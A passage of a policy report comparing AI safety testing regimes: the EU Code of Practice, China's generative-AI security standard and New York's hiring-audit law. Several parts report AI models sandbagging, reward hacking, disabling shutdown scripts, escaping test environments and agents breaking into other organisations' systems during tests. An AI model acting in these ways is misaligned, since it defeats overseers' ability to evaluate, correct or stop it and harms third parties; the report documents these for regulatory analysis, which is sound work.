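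OpenAI presented the pilot as a way of meeting the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but the pilot is poor evidence that the accord led to new testing. Altman had made the broader promise on 12 September, 17 days before the signing, after Anthropic made a similar one. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI had already described outside assessments as a way to validate its safety claims and guard against blind spots.

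The pilot also returns to the subject of persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its framework. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's old persuasion category measured how much a model could help a propagandist, whereas Transluce will examine whether OpenAI would notice a model that manipulated people without being asked.

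## The EU Code of Practice and its four mandatory risks

Frontier developers chose which risks their own safety frameworks cover, but in the European Union the law sets out the risks first. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce their "systemic risks", which it defines broadly. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, turns that duty into specific steps. It makes testing compulsory for only four risks, and discrimination, which the first draft listed, is not one of them.

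### The Act's definition

Under Article 3, a risk from general-purpose AI counts as systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
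- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to their customers.

The list of five interests makes the definition broad. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security as examples of systemic risk. Safety is only one of the five interests, much as it was one of seven traits in NIST's framework, so a model that discriminates would threaten fundamental rights rather than safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, uses "safety" even more narrowly. It limits the "safety component" of a product to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, which is close to the old engineers' definition.

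The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies to providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The Code was supposed to supply the list of tests, and to some extent the definition of a passing result, that the article leaves out.

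### From six risks to four

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and they took comments from companies, civil society groups and other experts over several rounds. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a list of further risks that companies could choose to assess.

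The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keeps the same four and calls them "specified systemic risks":

- **CBRN:** a model makes attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials significantly easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
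- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The four mandatory risks still include automated AI research under loss of control, which covers models that create or improve other models on their own. They include discrimination only where the manipulation entry mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or sex. That entry does not cover a model that ranks women's job applications lower, because such a model manipulates nobody.

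Nobody tested a model under the six-risk draft, so there is no earlier level of testing to compare with, and the shorter list provides no evidence about dilution.

The four risks are mandatory only for companies that sign the Code. The Code is a voluntary way to meet the Act's obligations, and companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. The newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported 29 signatories in early 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

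### What a signatory must do about the four

Commitment 2 requires signatories to identify the systemic risks from each model, always including the four specified risks. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might come about, gathers outside information such as incident records, tests the model, and estimates both the probability and the severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues found no company that combined probability and severity in its risk tolerance, so this requirement is a real addition. But the Code accepts estimates in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

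The testing rules in Appendix 3 are much more exacting than anything in the American documents. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, with at least as much skill as whoever might misuse it, and must guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They need access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must check whether the safeguards hold up against people trying to break them. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Each tester should have a qualification such as a doctorate in a relevant subject, experience developing a widely used evaluation, or three years' work in the field.

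Independent outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, judged partly by whether it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The other is for a company that searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone qualified. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, whereas the White House accord of 2026 left the term undefined. Taken literally, the Code's definition might rule out an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer, and there are few evaluators to choose from.

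For each of the four risks, the Code also requires the company to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must then explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail. The company chooses the tiers and the margin, a choice Starr would have left to elected bodies.

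The consequences of failing the assessment are clearer than in most company pledges. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework and can see where the company has set its tiers.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, three months before the final Code appeared. By signing the Code, it took on a duty to set measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, and companies have since rewritten their frameworks to fit the Code. The Code is a public document, and by naming this harm it created a testing duty that OpenAI had just stopped imposing on itself. This is the mechanism behind the strengthening claim, although a duty to test does not guarantee testing.

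### Is the rest optional?

Discrimination could fairly be called optional in the March draft, but the final Code requires companies to at least consider it. Every signatory must compile a list of other risks that could be systemic, starting from the Act's five interests and drawing on a long set of examples. These include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and non-consensual sexual images.

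It can leave discrimination out of its tests. After compiling the list, the company analyses each risk against three "essential characteristics" taken from the Act's definition, and keeps only the risks it judges systemic. Suppose it looks at stereotyping in job recommendations. If older and weaker models stereotype just as much, the company can conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and strike it off. Britain's institute found roughly this pattern in image generators. The duties then divide as follows:

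| Duty | The four specified risks | Other risks judged systemic | Risks considered and struck off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model and estimate the harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set a level of acceptable risk | Measurable tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit | No |
| Bring in outside testers | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, with two exceptions | No |

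The company must record its key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so an official can ask why the company dropped discrimination as a risk. The public may never learn the answer, because the company only has to publish summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code's testing duties apply to each risk separately, so a company that adds a fifth risk has to find another team with the right expertise and, for most methods, about 20 more business days. It can't meet the Code by cutting the time it spends testing for biological weapons. But the same rule gives the company a reason not to find a fifth risk, because the company both decides whether a risk such as discrimination is systemic and pays for the extra tests if it decides that it is.

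Bias appears in two other places. "Discriminatory bias" is on a list of tendencies that companies treat as potential sources of systemic risk, along with hallucination (stating false things as fact) and lawlessness. And when a model contributes to a serious incident, the company must report it, whether or not it had listed the risk involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A signatory that never tested for discrimination could still have to report it after the harm occurred.

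### Capability or reach

The dispute over the list is about the Act's first condition. In a statement issued with the final Code and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the drafting group called specificity to frontier capabilities the core of the definition. They had written the chapter assuming that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it. They worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to state that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier.

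Civil society groups disagree, as do several members of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act and protested to the Commission in March 2025. In their view, a model can create a systemic risk simply because so many people and organisations use it. If thousands of employers screen applicants with the same mediocre model, one bias in it can shut the same people out of all those jobs. They also objected that a voluntary code should not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed.

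The wording better supports the drafters' view that adoption alone does not make a risk systemic. The definition treats reach and harmful effects as alternative ways to have a significant impact on the market, but neither replaces the separate requirement of high-impact capabilities. The mediocre hiring model meets the second condition and probably the third, but not the first.

Whether discrimination falls within the definition depends on what "specific to" means, which the Act doesn't explain. On a strict reading, a risk must be one that only the most advanced models pose. This would exclude a good deal of the Code's own list, because weaker models also help people write malware and propaganda. It would also mean that a risk stopped being systemic as soon as cheaper models caught up, when it might be at its most widespread. On a looser reading, the risk must arise from, or grow with, what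 advanced models can do. Some discrimination would then qualify, because an employer is more likely to hand over the whole hiring decision to a model that can read applications, conduct interviews and write the rejection letters.

Other parts of the Act favour the looser reading. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities *or its impact* are equivalent to those of the most capable models, and the criteria include the number of business users. Under the strict reading, a provider designated for its model's reach might have no systemic risks to assess, which would make the designation pointless. The Act's explanatory recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Its list of dangers identified by international approaches includes harmful bias and discrimination, along with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and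 loss of control. The Code cites this recital to justify its four specified risks. A recital can't override an article, but it would be hard for the Code's drafters to justify relying on this one for weapons while ignoring what it says about bias.

The final text is a defensible compromise between these readings, since it makes companies consider discrimination without declaring it systemic in advance. Its weakness is that it leaves companies to decide whether discrimination is systemic. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the four specified risks as examples of large-scale harm that providers must address, and adds a fifth, "threats to fundamental rights". This news notice doesn't amend the Code, but it suggests that the Commission would not accept an assessment that covered only the four specified risks.

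### What public benchmarks cover

Even a company that wanted to test for everything on the Code's lists would find few public tests for some of it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They checked the results against a sample of 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

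On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. These three capabilities fall under loss of control, one of the four risks for which the Code requires testing.

The collection explains much of the result:

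| Benchmark | Questions | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Knowledge of 57 subjects |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social bias |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Common sense |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | Varied reasoning tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Expert knowledge |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Repeating falsehoods |

These benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, a format poorly suited to testing self-replication. To find out whether a model can copy itself, a tester gives it a computer and a task, as Britain's institute did. The zero is therefore accurate for exam-style benchmarks, but it doesn't cover other kinds of testing.

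More importantly, the study leaves out developers' private tests, where most work on dangerous capabilities takes place. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would itself be risky. The results also depend on which of the publicly mentioned tests were selected. Prandi and colleagues record that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but it is not among the six. They chose the six by reviewing five companies' documents, dropping coding and mathematics benchmarks as less relevant to safety, and adding Humanity's Last Exam, although none of the documents had featured it.

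They also read the Code too strictly when they say companies must evaluate the capabilities and tendencies it lists. The Code calls these potential sources of risk, to be considered when identifying risks. A gap in coverage suggests that the available tools may be inadequate, but it doesn't show that any company has broken the Code. The study concludes more cautiously that public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show compliance.

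The headline averages also understate how much public benchmarks cover bias. BBQ, which consists entirely of questions about social bias, supplies 30% of the collection but gets only one-sixth of the weight when the shares are averaged by benchmark. Public coverage is almost the opposite of the Code's priorities. There are tens of thousands of existing questions about bias, which a company may decide it doesn't need to test for, and none about escaping oversight, which it must test for. The lack of a bias duty in the Code therefore has little to do with whether bias can be measured.

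### Where the bias tests went

The Act requires checks for bias in its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, not in its rules for models. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on sale, against metrics and pass marks that the provider has set in advance. For most of these uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance.

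Unlike the Code, these rules apply whether or not a bias is new, large in scale or specific to advanced AI, so they cover even a simple scoring program that treats women worse. They also apply to systems with a known use, which makes discrimination easier to measure.

But the duty falls on whoever provides the finished system. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model must check the tool for bias, even though another company made its main component. Habli's point about access applies here, because the small company usually can't inspect the model's training data. The model's developer can, but it has no matching duty under the Code unless it judges the bias systemic.

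The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union gave as reasons that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The dates now stand as follows:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Office can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
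| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Hiring systems were originally due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring program bought in November 2027 for years without anyone having tested it under the Act.

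The amendments do make bias testing easier in one way. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a tester often needs to know people's ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts the use of that data. The Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amendments extend it, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to providers of other AI systems and models. A frontier developer may therefore use sensitive data to look for bias where strictly necessary, but the exception does not require it to.

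The Code mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images only among its examples of risks to consider, but a separate ban took effect in December 2026. Under the ban, a provider may not sell a system that is intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the amending regulation, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider probably could not demonstrate that without testing, and the regulation expressly protects legitimate red-teaming for child abuse material. By using a specific prohibition, lawmakers gave this harm a stricter rule than any of the Code's four risks without first having to agree that it was systemic.

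### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

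On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, which covered safety, security and how they train their models.

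The office then turned to the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over two such incidents. In one, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in the other, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Discrimination is not among the subjects that the Commission has named publicly.

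A spokesman had already said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls a recall the strongest measure in the Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility over particular incidents.

It is less certain that the office could use such powers against a test that went wrong. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts have questioned how far the powers extend. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory test and into a real company fits neither category well, because the developer did not mean to test it in the real world but the harm happened there. The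 Code is broader, because its signatories promise to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office could still examine the finished model once the company offered it in Europe, but it might have no power over the experiment.

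## China's security standard for generative AI

Under the EU Code, a company must test for loss of control but may decide that discrimination needs no test. China's rules for public chatbots instead set a numerical pass mark for an exam on political content, discrimination, commercial violations, privacy and reliability, and include no test for weapons or loss of control. The exam first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The current version is in a national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, published by the State Administration for Market Regulation (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025.

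### One word for safety and security

Both Chinese titles use the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". The Chinese drafters chose "security" for their English titles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, mostly chose "safety", reasoning that the documents deal mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. Britain's 2025 change of name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute would be hard to express with this word.

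CSET's reason fits only part of the text. A chatbot may get a medical fact wrong by accident, but it usually produces separatist propaganda only when a user asks for it. Lin and colleagues would classify the first as a safety failure and the second as a security failure. Under the Chinese documents, both are failures of *anquan* and are tested for in the same assessment.

The two documents share a list of 31 risks in five groups:

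| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, danger to health | 20 |
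| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medical or counselling services | 20 |

NIST's framework treated safety, fairness, privacy and reliability as separate traits of a trustworthy system. China's standard puts them all under *anquan*, along with political obedience. Harming the "national image" is on the same list as promoting terrorism. The China Media Project objects in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that key parts of the Chinese state's view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Unlike Albergotti's worry about overstretched agencies, this objection concerns whether some items on the list are harms at all, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini take for granted even in their broad definition.

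The list also gives discrimination a firmer place than the EU Code does, with nine kinds of discrimination and at least 450 test questions covering them. But the exam checks individual answers for discriminatory content. It would have missed the career bias that Britain's institute found by comparing answers, because advising one teenager to become a historian is harmless on its own.

The political tests probably did not originate with the word *anquan*. TC260-003 takes its category of "illegal and unhealthy information" from earlier rules on online content, which had already defined 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types. The government would probably have regulated chatbots' political content whatever term it used, although the numerical exam was new.

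### How the exam works

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, and updates it at least monthly. The 2025 standard also requires the bank to cover every language and medium the service offers. The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people check the chatbot's answers. Software checks another sample of at least 1,000, using keywords or a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories). In both samples, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

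A chatbot could do well on this exam by refusing to answer almost anything. The documents therefore add two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The should-answer bank covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health, so a chatbot that always avoids Chinese history will fail. Testing for excessive refusal is good design, whatever one thinks of the politics, and few of the Western documents discussed so far do it.

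The company must check its training data too, and the pass marks there are higher:

| Material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
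| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark allows one failure in ten, as does the lowest integrity level for industrial protective systems. The comparison is loose because testers choose questions likely to provoke bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use, which neither document estimates, should be much lower.

### Who runs it, and what a failure means

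Under TC260-003, the company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the whole safety assessment, and the person responsible for the legal part must sign the report. The company also writes the questions and the rules for judging the answers.

The exam gets its force from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, and in practice they cannot launch without that filing. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes TC260-003 as a supporting document for the Measures. A company that files should carry out the TC260-003 assessment and submit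 the report. TC260-003 also required companies that built services on another company's foundation model to use a model that had been filed, which gave model developers a further reason to file. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

A bad result doesn't automatically stop a launch. Under TC260-003, an assessment can conclude that the service meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all. A company that misses a requirement must explain why, and either prove that another measure works equally well or describe how it plans to comply. TC260-003 does not specify how the regulator should respond to a report of partial compliance, so the regulator can decide.

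The 2025 standard drops the signatures and the overall conclusion. It describes each check so that a regulator or outside evaluator could carry it out too, by reading records, interviewing staff and prompting the chatbot. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese developers compete intensely and release models quickly. Some of the companies assessed under the standard (Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek) helped to draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

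Even so, these documents specify testing more fully than most of the others so far. They name 31 risks, require the company to test for them, set a pass mark and link the result to a government filing. By contrast, the narrow company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded mostly lack numerical limits on safeguards. A standard can therefore cover many risks and still set a pass mark, but the way this one combines them causes another problem.

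### What an average can hide

If a company spreads 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A chatbot that fails every question on three risks gives about 97 bad answers. If it makes no other mistakes, it scores 90.3% and passes. Failing every question on a fourth risk would lower the score to 87.1%.

The minimum counts don't prevent this. They add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can choose which risks the other 870 cover. If it gives a risk only the minimum of 20, that risk makes up 1% of the bank, and a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of its questions. The seven risks in the group on other people's rights could have only 140 questions in total. A chatbot could fail all of them, by defaming people, leaking their personal information or endangering their health, and still score about 93% if it passed the rest.

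The minimums are also fixed numbers rather than shares, so they count for less as the bank grows:

| Question bank | Risks the chatbot fails completely | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions spread evenly over 31 risks | Any 3 | 90.3% |
| 2,000 questions, 50 on each failed risk | 4 kinds of discrimination | 90.0% |
| 2,000 questions, 20 on each failed risk | All 7 violations of other people's rights | 93.0% |
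| 10,000 questions, 20 on each failed risk | All 14 risks in the last three groups | 97.2% |

The scores assume that the chatbot answers everything else acceptably. Few real chatbots would, so the table shows what the rule permits rather than what is likely.

None of the 31 risks has its own numerical pass mark. The 2025 standard has a separate check for intellectual property, but it only requires the service to handle the test questions "effectively". The refusal exam offers some extra protection against political content and discrimination. If a chatbot answers all 20 questions on one forbidden subject in a bank of 500 and refuses the rest, its refusal rate is 96% and it passes, but answering all 40 questions on two subjects lowers the rate to 92% and it fails. The exam doesn't have to cover the other 14 risks, and it includes only questions that a chatbot should refuse outright.

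TC260-003 further weakens the minimums by setting them with the word "should", because results on "should" provisions cannot change the overall conclusion. The 2025 translation words the minimums more firmly, but they appear in an appendix marked "for reference".

Adding risks to the list can therefore dilute the test. If the list doubled to 62 risks and the questions were spread evenly, a chatbot could fail six risks completely and still pass. This happens because the score is averaged across risks, so requiring 90% on every risk would prevent it, whatever the length of the list. That rule would need a bigger exam to be reliable. If a chatbot answers 32 questions on a risk without a failure, we can conclude only that its true failure rate is probably below about 9%. Asking 1,000 questions on each of the 31 risks would take 31,000 in all. Software could ask them easily, but people would still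 have to check a large share of the answers.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

TC260-003 mentions all three dangers in one sentence. It requires providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on the risk that someone uses AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

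This sentence doesn't lead to any test, because it is in chapter 4 and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. None of the 31 risks mentions weapons of mass destruction, malware or escape from human control. A company could include weapons questions under terrorism, danger to health or "other content prohibited by laws", but it doesn't have to, and a model could fail all of them and still have a passing average.

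The 2025 standard leaves the sentence out. Its cybersecurity provisions deal with attacks on the AI system. Companies must audit their code, look for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) and monitor for malicious inputs. The standard doesn't require anyone to measure how well a model could attack other people's computers.

Loss of control would be hard to examine with a bank of questions anyway, as the public benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues counted showed.

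### The governance frameworks

On 15 September 2025, after GB/T 45654 was published but before it took effect, TC260 named many of the missing dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which replaced a first version from 2024. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes were a more refined classification of risks and principles for grading them.

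The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks in the new version, which warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the phrase means people losing control of dangerous knowledge, rather than of an AI system. According to China Daily, the concern is that extremists might use models to design and make such weapons, because models learn from broad collections of text that may include the basics, and some can also look up further material. The framework also adds a category of "derivative" risks to society, including disruption of employment.

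The frameworks are not binding. In an interview published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. That might give it some practical force, but regulators can't use it to fail a company on a test it doesn't include.

TC260 released that version at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about loss of control. It cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that deliberately did worse once they detected an evaluation. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their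 scores, much like the incidents the EU began investigating that autumn. Its cybersecurity section warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide to launch a cyberattack without being told to.

Version 3.0 also has a separate category for risks from robots, including injuries to people. Like version 2.0, it warns of emotional dependence on AI, and the risks it lists include foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. Few Western definitions of AI safety would include a trade restriction, but *anquan* easily covers one, since a country without chips is insecure in an ordinary sense.

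Version 3.0 gives guidance and does not create a new legal duty to test, though one may follow for agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. The proposals include security testing and evaluation. They concentrate on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but also cover limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI expects a general framework standard first. If a later standard requires testing and can be traced to these warnings, it would be good evidence for the strengthening claim.

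The Chinese government seems undecided about misuse and loss of control. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that both had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about them.

### What people test in practice

Chinese researchers were studying these dangers before TC260 wrote a framework about them. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months. The papers' subjects included misuse in biology and chemistry, and whether language models seek power.

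Some testing goes beyond the national standard. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A model could pass every test in GB/T 45654 and still do badly on this one. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. An engineer would consider severity as well as likelihood.

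The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also runs safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute invited companies to register for them, so a developer that expects a poor result can presumably choose not to take part.

Concordia AI runs its own tests through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The Chinese standard can't have contributed much to any improvement on weapons or cyberattacks, since it requires no tests for either.

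Developers have taken some steps of their own. In autumn 2026 the newsletter covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, efforts to curb offensive cyber use of the Kimi models, and DeepSeek's work to stop agents from cheating to get a high score. These steps respond to particular dangers and don't show that Chinese developers routinely test for them before release.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, never refused to build attacks when nobody stated a criminal purpose. A content exam built from forbidden questions would likely miss this and give the model credit for refusing openly malicious requests. A keyword filter would probably have let the requests to build attacks through too, because security professionals use the same words.

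## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers a single harm, discrimination by software that helps employers choose staff. It requires an independent audit that measures this harm with one metric and reports separate figures for each sex and racial group, whereas China's exam averages 31 risks into one score. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. The law doesn't mention safety, but its narrow focus and specific requirements make it a useful comparison with documents that start from a general idea of AI safety.

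### Which tools count, and who may audit them

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and which "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. This includes programs that only screen applications at an early stage, but not spam filters or spreadsheets.

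The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined the key phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job.

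An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the department keeps no list of approved auditors, so the employer or the vendor picks one.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, although the employer doesn't have to provide one.

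The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so fines for a full year at the top rate would total about $547,000.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is then:

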